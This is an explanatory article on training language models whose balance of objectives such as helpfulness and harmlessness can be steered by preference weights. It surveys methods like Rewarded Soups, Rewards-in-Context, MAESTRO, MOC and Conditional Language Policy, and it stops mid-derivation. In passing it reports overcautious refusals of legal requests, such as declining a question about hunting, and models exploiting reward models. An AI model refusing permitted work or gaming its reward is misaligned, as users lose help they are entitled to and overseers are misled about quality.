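# Conditioning a language model on preference weights: through the prompt or through the parameters

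## What does it mean to condition one model on preference weights?

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. This later stage usually serves several conflicting objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and humour. Ordinary training fixes one balance between them for every user. When a model is conditioned on preference weights, the user or operator can adjust that balance by supplying a few numbers for how much each objective matters, and the same model answers differently as the numbers change.

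### Reward models and conflicting objectives

To train for an objective, developers need a way to measure it. The usual instrument is a reward model: a language model with an extra output that gives one score for a prompt and a response. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the response they preferred above the score of the other. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry loss, which training minimises on average over all comparisons:

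loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A two-point difference corresponds to a probability of about 88% that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. The trained reward model then scores the language model's responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

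Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard example of conflicting objectives. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for each. Reward models trained mainly on one objective did much worse than chance on the other. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They suggest that a model can score very well on harmful requests by replying "I can't answer that", which only requires recognising such requests, while a helpful answer takes much more skill. Their partial remedy was to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which is also a choice of balance that the developer makes before anyone uses the model.

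Tanwar and Atanasova measured the conflict inside reward models by training 54 of them on the same data, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. On average, the models trained for both preserved only 57% of the correct judgements that at least one single-objective model had made on helpfulness tasks, and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These models were small, and Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models handle both objectives better, so the figures may overstate the problem at today's sizes. But even a larger model cannot both answer a dangerous question in full and decline it.

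### Preference weights and the weighted reward

Preference weights, written w, are non-negative numbers, one per objective, that add up to 1. If harmlessness is listed first and helpfulness second, w = (0.8, 0.2) gives harmlessness four times the weight of helpfulness. The set of all possible values of w is called the weight simplex. With two objectives it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with three it is a triangle.

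Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, show what a change of weights does. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow weights written into its prompt. They asked it which animals a person can hunt for fun:

- At (0, 1), with all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, rabbits and larger game such as elk, moose and bear, and called hunting a fun way to spend time outdoors.
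- At (0.5, 0.5) it gave a similar list, and added that the user should check local laws and hold the proper licences.
- At (1, 0), with all the weight on harmlessness, it replied: "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

Hunting is legal in many places, so the last reply is the same easy refusal that Bai and colleagues found four years earlier. Here it appears only when someone asks for harmlessness alone.

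Training connects the weights to behaviour through the weighted reward, which researchers also call linear scalarization:

r(x, y, w) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₘrₘ(x, y)

Suppose a full answer scores 2 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness, and a refusal scores 9 and 1. With weights of 0.5 on each, the answer's weighted score is 5.5 and the refusal's is 5, so training favours the answer. With 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the scores are 3.4 and 7.4, so training favours the refusal.

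The formula doesn't rescale the scores, so if one reward model's scores vary ten times as widely as another's, the first model's objective will dominate even at equal weights. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) therefore puts all rewards on a common scale before weighting them. This improved the results for helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models tested, but helped less reliably on other tasks.

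A second term usually accompanies the weighted reward. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained hard against one will find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore charge a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, use, training maximises the average of

(1 − α) · r(x, y, w) − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

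where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, developers take responses that the new model generates, compare the probability each model gives them, and average the logarithm of the ratio. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

The strength of the KL penalty varies widely. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty, while Lee and colleagues used 0.2. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, drops it on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. These differences matter when comparing results, because Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, so a weaker penalty can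 by itself produce higher scores.

### Good trade-offs and steerable models

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates, so improving a result on the front on one objective means making it worse on another. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so researchers run a model at several preference weights, average its scores at each weight over many test prompts, and compare the resulting points with those of other methods.

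The invented scores below, for three models at three settings, show how the usual measures work. Each pair gives average harmlessness, then average helpfulness.

| Preference weights | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (2, 9) | (3, 9) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (7, 7) | (6, 6) | (7, 7) |
| (1, 0) | (8, 6) | (9, 2) | (9, 3) |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 61 | 48 | 61 |
| Span on each objective | 2 | 7 | 6 |

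Hypervolume is the area that a model's points dominate, measured from a reference point. For Model A, the point (6, 8) covers a rectangle of 48, (7, 7) adds a strip of 7, and (8, 6) adds a strip of 6, for a total of 61. Span is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on one objective as the weights vary. Span is one part of steerability, which is how widely and how predictably the model's behaviour changes with the weights.

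Model B has the widest span but the worst trade-offs, since Model C dominates it at every setting. B's extra range consists entirely of lower scores. Models A and C have the same hypervolume, and both give 7 and 7 to a person who wants an even balance. But a person who wants helpfulness above all gets 9 from C and only 8 from A, because A hardly responds to the request. Wang and colleagues treat pushing the front outwards and stretching it as separate aims.

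Both kinds of mismatch occur in real tests. Karouzos and Aletras trained models to solve mathematics problems while obeying instructions about format. On a model of 27 billion parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), a rival method that routes between separately trained experts had an accuracy span of 0.767, against 0.483 for their own method, LambdaMix. But the rival method's hypervolume was lower, at 0.823 against 0.890, because its extra range was towards lower accuracy. The opposite mismatch occurred in their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, where they trained a version of LambdaMix with equal weights throughout and then tested it at eleven settings. Its hypervolume was only 6% below that of the full method, but its helpfulness span was about one sixteenth as wide, so hypervolume alone would not have shown that the control did almost nothing.

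Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With the reference point at (5, 5), Model A scores 6 and Model C scores 4, but with it at (−2, −2), C leads by 101 to 97. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar reversal. Lee and colleagues place their reference point just below the worst scores among the compared methods, so adding one poor method can move it. Hypervolumes from different papers should not be compared.

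Predictability has to be checked separately. Karouzos and Aletras count reversals, cases where raising an objective's weight lowers its average score. A model without reversals can still be awkward to control, because equal steps in the weights generally do not produce equal steps along the front, as Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF*. A small change in the weights may move the results a long way in one region and hardly at all in another.

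Even when a model's average scores follow the preference weights, the scores of a single answer may not. Karouzos and Aletras asked one LambdaMix model about manipulation techniques in marketing. As the weight on helpfulness went from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness score of its reply fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8.

### Training separate models, and averaging them

Without conditioning, a developer who wants to offer several balances between objectives has to train a separate model, called a specialist, for each fixed set of preference weights. Lee and colleagues trained eleven specialists with 7 billion parameters each, using weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0). This took 101.94 GPU hours, or more than nine per specialist. With weights in steps of 0.1, the number of combinations rises from 11 for two objectives to 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Specialists are still useful as a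 baseline, because each one is trained for exactly the balance on which researchers test it.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a much cheaper approach. Rewarded Soups trains one specialist per objective, then averages their parameters in proportion to the preference weights:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₘθₘ

Here θ₁ stands for all the parameters of the first specialist, and so on. Two objectives require two training runs. After that, a weighted average of the two specialists' parameters gives a model for any balance between the objectives, with no further training.

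It is not obvious that this should work, since a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues attribute the success to the specialists starting from the same pretrained model, which keeps them close enough together for the models between them to work too. In their tests on summaries, the averaged models did better than a straight line between the two specialists' scores would predict, and came close to specialists trained at intermediate weights. Rame and colleagues measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Rewarded Soups scored 0.367 against 0.340 for the specialists on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

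The weakness is that training never tests an intermediate balance. Wang and colleagues found that Rewarded Soups did worse at those settings than models trained across the whole range. They also proved that combining specialists this way can fail when the best behaviours for the separate rewards are not aligned.

### Low-rank adapters

Storing even two or three complete copies of a large model is expensive, and most of the methods in this field avoid it with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of big matrices of parameters. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

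W = W₀ + BA

The inner dimension of the product is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it takes only 65,536 numbers to store. The matrix B starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced what they had to save for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. The correction can also be added into W₀ before use so that it doesn't slow the model down. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

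### The two routes

A conditioned model has to receive w somewhere. With prompt-level conditioning, the weights join the input and the parameters stay the same for every preference:

y ~ π( · | w, x; θ )

With parameter-level conditioning, the prompt stays as it was and some of the parameters become a function of the weights:

y ~ π( · | x; θ(w) )

In both lines, y is the response that the model π generates. MAESTRO puts the preference weights in the prompt, with a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Rewards-in-Context and Directional Preference Alignment also use the prompt, but they state target scores or a direction instead of percentages. Other methods apply the preference weights to the parameters. LambdaMix mixes one LoRA adapter per objective in proportion to w, Conditional Language Policy averages several copies of selected parameters, and Panacea (Zhong, Ma and colleagues,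 2024) inserts the preference weights into the adapters themselves. Conditional Language Policy also has an option to use both the prompt and the parameters.

Rewarded Soups also computes its parameters from w, but its training differs from that of methods such as MAESTRO, LambdaMix and Panacea. In those methods, each training step draws a set of preference weights at random, generates responses under those weights, and uses the same weights to combine the reward scores. The model is therefore trained on responses it generates at intermediate weights.

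Writing the weights into the prompt of an ordinary model achieves little. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested models on requests to change properties of a text such as its reading difficulty and formality. Even strong models made unrequested changes, and larger or newer models hardly reduced the overall error. Lee and colleagues gave their base model and their trained model the same preference prefixes, on a pair of objectives that the training had not covered. The trained model's scores ranged four to five times as widely as the base model's.

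## How is a preference written into the prompt?

A prompt can carry a preference as reward targets, as a direction vector or as the preference weights themselves. For a user who cares a great deal about harmlessness and a little about helpfulness, they might look like this:

- Reward targets are scores that the response should reach, such as 4 for harmlessness and −0.8 for helpfulness, on whatever scales the reward models use.
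- A direction vector states the trade-off as a direction in reward space. It has one number per objective and a length of 1, as in (0.97, 0.24), and a negative number asks for less of something.
- Preference weights would simply be (0.8, 0.2).

In each case the preference appears in the prompt as a few digits, and the model has to learn what they mean. A model given target scores learns to produce responses with those scores, while one given a direction vector or preference weights learns to maximize a weighted combination of scores.

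### Reward targets: Rewards-in-Context

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B without reinforcement learning, using about 160,000 existing prompts and responses from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Reward models score every response on every objective. The method then rescales each objective's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds them to one decimal place, and adds them to the prompt, each after a label for its objective. A refusal might get 1.6 for harmlessness and −1.2 for helpfulness, while a full answer to the same question might get −0.9 for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness.

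Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises

loss = −Σᵢ log π( yᵢ | x, r₁, …, rₘ, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ )

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the response and r₁ to rₘ are the response's own scores. Since the scores come before the response, the model learns what kind of response goes with which scores. Poor responses help too, because they show the model what a score of −2 looks like, so this stage needs no filtering. After training, the order of events reverses: someone writes down the scores first, and the model generates a response to match.

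The existing data has a gap where it matters most, as most responses have middling scores and few are near the Pareto front. Yang and colleagues therefore added an online stage, in which the partly trained model produces new training data:

1. They draw 20,000 prompts at random and attach ambitious targets: the maximum on every objective except one, and a random value on the remaining one.
2. The model generates a response to each prompt, and the reward models score it.
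3. A filter discards every response that fails to beat a threshold on any objective. The threshold is the 70th percentile, so a response survives if it is in the top 30% on at least one objective.
4. The model trains for another 4,000 steps on the survivors, together with original examples that passed the same filter.

This filter, called multi-objective rejection sampling, is fairly lenient. If the scores on two objectives were independent, it would keep 51% of the responses. It also keeps responses that are excellent on one objective and terrible on the other, which are needed to train the model for users with extreme preferences. In the paper's tests, the first stage alone produced a considerable Pareto front, and the online stage improved it.

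### From preference weights to reward targets

Users of Rewards-in-Context still state preference weights, so a formula has to convert the weights into targets. The obvious one is linear:

target = min + w · (max − min)

where min and max are the ends of that objective's reward range. Yang and colleagues found that this works comparatively badly, and the arithmetic suggests why. If rewards run from −4 to 4, a weight of 0.5 becomes a target of 0, which is the score of an average response in the training data. A user who wants both qualities equally would be asking for mediocrity in both.

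Their alternative starts from an idealised optimisation problem. Let zᵢ, between 0 and 1, be how far up its range objective i gets. The task is to choose the z's that maximise

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ, subject to (z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + … + zₘᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The limit on the right stands in for the unknown Pareto front, and p sets its shape. With two objectives and p = 2, the front is a quarter circle, and the best point on it lies in the direction of the weights:

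zᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²)

The target is then min + zᵢ · (max − min). As p grows towards infinity, the quarter circle swells into a square. The best point of a square is its outer corner, with the maximum on both objectives, whatever the weights are. That would ignore the user, so Yang and colleagues adjusted this version by hand:

target = max, if w ≥ 1/m

target = min + m · w · (max − min), if w < 1/m

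The main experiments used this adjusted version. For example, suppose w = (0.8, 0.2), with harmlessness first, and both rewards range from −4 to 4. Harmlessness has more than half of the weight, so its target is 4. The target for helpfulness is −4 + 2 × 0.2 × 8 = −0.8. The table compares the three formulas, with the harmlessness target first in each pair.

| Preference weights | Linear | Quarter circle (p = 2) | Adjusted square (p = ∞) |
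|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (2.4, −2.4) | (3.8, −2.1) | (4, −0.8) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1.7, 1.7) | (4, 4) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (−2.4, 2.4) | (−2.1, 3.8) | (−0.8, 4) |

The quarter circle and the adjusted square gave very similar results in their tests, and both did better than the linear formula. With three or more objectives, however, the adjusted square can turn different preferences into the same prompt. For example, weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) both produce the maximum on the first two objectives and the minimum on the third.

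All three formulas need the range of each reward to convert a preference weight, which is a fraction, into a target score. For example, a weight of 0.2 can't become a target of −0.8 until the ends of the scale are set. The highest and lowest scores in a dataset may come from a few unusual responses, so Yang and colleagues instead used the extremes of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, which are about ±4. A range that is too wide produces targets that no response can reach, and one that is too narrow leaves out the best scores the model can achieve. Equal weights give targets of (4, 4), which are four standard deviations above average on two conflicting objectives, so reaching them depends on the model's ability to go beyond its training data.

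### What the targets achieved, and where they fail

In the 2024 experiments, Rewards-in-Context gave better fronts than Rewarded Soups and than specialists trained by reinforcement learning at five settings, and it used about a tenth of the specialists' GPU hours. Its lead was large on summaries of Reddit posts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other methods did worse because of forgetting. The original Llama-2 model was already faithful to the posts, but the ordinary fine-tuning from which the other methods started had made it less so, and this was hard to reverse with reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context starts from the original model, and a high target for faithfulness could restore that model's faithfulness.

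Rewards-in-Context did less well in a later test. Lee and colleagues rescored the responses from several methods with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce the behaviour of particular reward models. Their explanation is plausible, although they developed a competing method.

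Anyone who can edit the prompt can also seek harmful output by setting the harmlessness target to the lowest score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend additional checks and filters. A prompt that puts no weight on harmlessness carries the same risk.

Two other methods closely resemble Rewards-in-Context. SteerLM (Dong et al., 2023) also uses supervised fine-tuning on responses labelled with their scores, but the scores take only a small number of values, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Unlike Rewards-in-Context, it does not aim its new training data at the Pareto front. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) puts the desired level of each objective in the prompt and trains the model to follow it, using data in which one response is preferred to another.

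Any method of this kind can be given a target it cannot reach. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. It may be impossible to summarise the play well in very few words. If so, the training data contains nothing like the requested combination, and the response may match neither score.

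### Direction vectors: Directional Preference Alignment

Wang, Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by putting a direction vector in the prompt. A direction only determines which of the possible responses is best, without requiring a particular score, and a best response always exists.

Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, needs a reward model that scores several properties at once. They built one from Mistral-7B, an open model, by adding an output layer that gives ten scores. Five come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated 37,000 responses for properties such as correctness and verbosity. The other five come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Because both datasets contain ratings, the reward model learns to predict them by minimising the squared error, instead of learning from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. All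 scores run from 0 to 100. The experiments used two objectives, verbosity and a helpfulness score that averages UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions.

The direction vector v = (v₁, v₂) has a length of 1, which means that v₁² + v₂² = 1. It gives each response a single score:

R(x, y, v) = v₁ · helpfulness + v₂ · verbosity

Suppose a long answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short answer scores 62 and 40. The direction (1, 0) counts only helpfulness, so the long answer scores higher, 70 to 62. The direction (0.8, −0.6) also penalizes verbosity, so the short answer scores higher, with 49.6 − 24 = 25.6 against 56 − 36 = 20 for the long one.

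Preference weights cannot be negative, while the components of a direction can, but this is mostly a difference of notation. If the second objective is brevity, defined as minus verbosity, weights of about (0.57, 0.43) rank all responses exactly as the direction (0.8, −0.6) does with verbosity, because the two scores differ only by a factor of 1.4.

Wang, Lin and colleagues train the model in repeated rounds. For each prompt, they draw five directions at random. The current model generates 16 responses for each direction, and the reward model scores them along that direction. Only the highest-scoring response goes into the training data. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give that response when the direction appears in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question.

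Training ran for four rounds. Each round restarted from the same initial model and used the half of the prompts that the previous round had not used, so that the model generated responses to prompts it had not just trained on. About 15% of each round's training data was original UltraFeedback responses, to limit forgetting.

The initial model had not been trained on direction vectors, so it could not produce suitably varied responses for the first round. Wang, Lin and colleagues instead trained a SteerLM model, which is conditioned on reward targets, and used it to generate 80 responses per prompt across a range of targets.

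The directions used in training spanned 45 degrees, from (1, 0), which rewards helpfulness alone, to (0.71, −0.71), which penalises verbosity as strongly as it rewards helpfulness. Training left out directions that reward verbosity, because helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together and a model trained for helpfulness alone already writes longer answers. As weights on helpfulness and brevity, this range runs from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so it excludes users who care more about brevity than about helpfulness.

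On 2,000 validation prompts, the model's front dominated the initial model and SteerLM from the first round onwards, and each further round improved it. It also dominated Zephyr-β, a well-regarded model of the time with the same starting point and a single fixed balance. However, the scores came from the reward model that had selected the training responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4-turbo as the judge, Directional Preference Alignment still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with Zephyr-β. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences. The stronger result is therefore that one model could give shorter or longer answers on request and still compete with a model built for a single balance.

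### Preference weights in words

Other methods write w itself into the prompt and train on the weighted reward, so they need no formula to turn weights into targets. MOC puts a numbered label and a weight for each objective before the user's question. MAESTRO gives the weights as percentages in an English sentence, then tells the model to prioritise the objectives with higher weights and briefly describes each objective. For example, it describes harmlessness as avoiding "harmful, unsafe, or unethical content" and humour as being brief and casual, with light asides.

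When Lee and colleagues removed the instructions and these descriptions, leaving only the percentages, MAESTRO covered less of the extremes of the front. The loss was greater for humour and helpfulness than for harmlessness and helpfulness. The base model has already learned something about the word "harmless", whereas a numbered label has no meaning until the model is trained with it. This may also help explain why MAESTRO could respond to a pair of objectives that was not in its training.

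MAESTRO and MOC both train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model generates a response under a given set of preference weights, and PPO makes that response more likely if its reward is higher than an estimate of the model's usual reward, and less likely if it is lower. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. MAESTRO applies PPO to the weighted reward and concentrates on the preference weights at which the model does worst.

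### MO-ODPO: learning from pairs of responses

Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use pairs of responses instead. Their method, MO-ODPO, builds on direct preference optimization, or DPO. As *Controllable Preference Optimization* explains in its background section, DPO relies on a mathematical relation between a reward function and the model that is optimal for it. This makes it possible to train on preferred and rejected responses directly, with the loss

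loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The loss falls when, compared with the starting model, the model raises the probability of the preferred response y⁺ by more than that of the rejected response y⁻. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the starting model.

Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. In MO-ODPO the model generates the responses during training, and the preference weights decide which one wins. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a training step works like this:

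1. Draw preference weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add up to 1, and write them into the prompt.
2. Generate two responses with the current model.
3. Score both on every objective, rescale each reward to between roughly 0 and 1, and calculate the weighted rewards.
4. Label the response with the higher weighted reward as preferred, and update the model with the DPO loss.

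In the earlier example, the full answer scores 2 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness, and the refusal scores 9 and 1. The answer has the higher weighted score when the weight on harmlessness is below about 0.53, and the refusal does above that. The same two responses therefore train the model to prefer the answer under some weights and the refusal under others, and it can learn both preferences only by using the weights in its prompt.

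The Dirichlet distribution has a concentration setting. Values below 1 make extreme weights more likely, a value of 1 makes all combinations of weights equally likely, and higher values make balanced weights more likely. Gupta and colleagues got their best results with 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another, so the setting needs tuning for each task. Their main experiments, which trained all the parameters of Google's PaLM 2, produced a front well spread across the preference weights.

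Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that spread. They had no runnable code for MO-ODPO, so they wrote their own version and used it to train LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA. They kept the original prompt template, loss and method of building pairs, and tried three learning rates, three Dirichlet concentrations and two values of β. The fronts collapsed, meaning the model scored much the same whatever weights it received. Training for four epochs (passes through the data) improved the results slightly but did not spread them out.

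Lee and colleagues trace the collapse partly to DPO's labels, which record which response won but not by how much. A win by 5.5 to 5 counts the same as one by 7.4 to 3.4. More seriously, the weights can change the label only if each response is better on a different objective. If one response scores 0.6 and 0.7 and the other 0.5 and 0.6, the first wins under all weights, so the pair doesn't teach the model to use them. A starting model whose responses vary too little will therefore generate pairs that teach it nothing about the trade-off. Since Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and updated all of its parameters, Lee and colleagues conclude that the front's width depends mainly on how steerable the model already is. They attribute the collapse to their own set-up, not to MO-ODPO in general.

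This account is reasonable, but they did not test its parts separately, and one of their other measurements fits it poorly. They compared how the two reward models ranked pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model before it was trained on either objective. On the same dataset, the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26.1% of pairs. If that holds for two responses to the same question, different weights should have changed the label in most cases. But the pairs may include responses to different questions, which MO-ODPO never compares. MAESTRO produced a wide front with the same base model and LoRA settings, so neither can be the whole reason for the collapse. The difference between DPO and PPO is a more likely cause, since PPO also uses the size of the reward.

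### MOC: preference weights that also act as targets

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, begin with a weakness of the weighted reward, which they illustrate with a small simulation. A fisherman has 200 steps to spend on fishing or gathering wood, and each step succeeds half the time, so he can expect 100 items however he divides his time. With a weight of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, gathering only wood gives a weighted reward of 60, while 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish give only 52. An agent that maximises the weighted reward will therefore spend every step on whichever activity has the larger weight, however small the difference. In their experiment, agents trained this way tended towards one activity even when the weights called for a mixture.

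Their method, Multi-Objective Control or MOC, therefore adds a penalty that pulls the rewards towards the preference weights. Training maximises

c₁ · (weighted PPO objective) − c₂ · max( 0, MSE(R̄, w) − φ )

Here R̄ contains the average reward on each objective under the weights w, and MSE is the mean squared difference between R̄ and w. The constant φ is a tolerance, set to 0.1 for language models, and the penalty is zero when the MSE is smaller than φ.

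A reward and a weight are only comparable if they are on similar scales, so MOC rescales each reward:

R = (r − mean) / (2 · standard deviation) + 1

The preference weights also serve as modest reward targets, since an average response gets 1 and a response two standard deviations below average gets 0. Suppose that w = (0.8, 0.2), with harmlessness first, and that the model's average rewards are (1, 1). The mean squared difference is (0.2² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.34, which exceeds the tolerance. The penalty then pushes both rewards down, helpfulness four times as hard as harmlessness, while the weighted objective pushes both up, mainly harmlessness. MOC can therefore discourage helpfulness even when it doesn't reduce harmlessness. He et al. accept this because they think a controllable model should match the user's preference and that higher rewards are not always better.

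The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and add up to 1, and MOC recalculates them at every step. In principle, it chooses them to make the mixture of the two gradients (the changes to the parameters that would improve each term fastest) as short as possible. If the mixture's length is above zero, a small step along it improves both terms; otherwise, no such step is left. The exact calculation would require several extra passes through a very large network, so MOC instead minimises an upper bound calculated from the rewards and PPO's estimates of how much better each response was than expected. This keeps the amount of computation close to that of training for a single objective, but the guarantee of improving both terms applies only to the exact calculation.

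In each training step, MOC takes a batch of prompts, assigns each prompt one of eleven fixed pairs of weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and adds the weights to the prompt. The model responds, the reward models score the responses, and MOC calculates the coefficients and updates the model with PPO.

He and colleagues report that MOC, tested on Llama-2 7B, reached a hypervolume of 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for the best of three other methods. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2 and 9.3. The other methods were Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and specialist models at five settings. MOC also handled weights between its eleven training settings.

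Control was measured with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of settings in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. MOC and the specialists scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91. With three objectives, MOC's average fell to 0.66, twice the 0.33 of Rewards-in-Context. For two objectives, the ranking depends on the angle of each result as seen from a fixed reference point, so a setting at which both rewards drop can still count as being in the right order.

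He and colleagues also tested the parts of their training objective separately, on the model Qwen2.5-7B. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so the tau values translate into pairs in the wrong order:

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward and penalty | 10.9 | 0.96 | 1 of 55 |
| Weighted reward only | 6.3 | 0.56 | 12 of 55 |
| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 | 27 of 55 |

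Used alone, the penalty gave no control and the weighted reward gave a fair amount, although He and colleagues call the penalty the part responsible for control. The penalty evidently helps when combined with the weighted reward, at least in this set-up. But it can't be essential to prompt-level conditioning in general, because MAESTRO trains on the weighted reward without such a penalty and still obtains a wide front for harmlessness and helpfulness.

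## How are preference weights written into the parameters?

Conditional Language Policy, LambdaMix and Panacea all compute their parameters from the preference weights by multiplying one set of numbers per objective by that objective's weight and adding up the results. Training changes only the numbers, not this rule.

The three methods differ mainly in how much they store separately for each objective. Conditional Language Policy stores the most. Panacea stores the least, with just two vectors per objective for each matrix it adapts.

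### Averaging copies: Conditional Language Policy

Conditional Language Policy, or CLP, generalises the formula of Rewarded Soups by letting the developer choose which parameters to copy. If S stands for the chosen parameters, CLP stores one copy of S per objective and a single shared copy of everything else. It then computes

S(w) = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₘSₘ

and runs the model with S(w) in place of S. Wang and colleagues tested three choices of S:

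- Full CLP copies every parameter, as Rewarded Soups does.
- Attention-only CLP copies the attention layers, in which the model combines information from different positions in the text.
- Final-layer CLP copies only the last matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. These scores, known as logits, determine the probabilities of the tokens.

Attention-only CLP responded to the weights nearly as well as full CLP, and final-layer CLP much less. On paper, the final layer had looked promising. With a KL penalty of strength α, the best possible model for a reward r gives each response a log-probability of

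log π_ref(y|x) + ((1 − α) / α) · r(x, y) + a constant

The best model's logits are linear in the reward. If the reward is an even mixture of two others, they are exactly the average of the logits of the best specialists for those two rewards. But each specialist would have its own internal state, whereas final-layer CLP has to use a single internal state for both objectives.

CLP can also let the user adjust the KL penalty. For this it mixes some of the starting model's parameters back in:

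S(w, α) = (1 − β) · (w₁S₁ + … + wₘSₘ) + β · S_ref

β = (α − α_min) / (α · (1 − α_min))

Here α_min is the weakest penalty used in training. When α equals α_min, β is 0 and the plain average remains. When α is 1, only the penalty counts, β is 1, and S returns to its original values. β rises steeply at first, reaching one half when α is only about 0.02 if α_min is 0.01. The formula for β follows from the log-probabilities above and is exact for them. It is only an approximation for parameters, but it gave Wang and colleagues better control than setting β equal to α.

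### What training on mixtures adds

All the copies in CLP start out identical to the original model. A training step then works as follows:

1. Draw preference weights for the whole batch of prompts, by default with all combinations equally likely.
2. Average the copies with these weights, and generate a response to each prompt.
3. Score the responses, rescale each reward to between roughly 0 and 1, and calculate the weighted reward minus the KL penalty.
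4. Update the parameters with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, comparing each reward with the prediction of a second network.

The second network predicts each objective's reward separately, so that the same preference weights can combine the predictions.

If g is the gradient for the averaged parameters S(w), the gradient for the copy that belongs to objective i is

gᵢ = wᵢ · g

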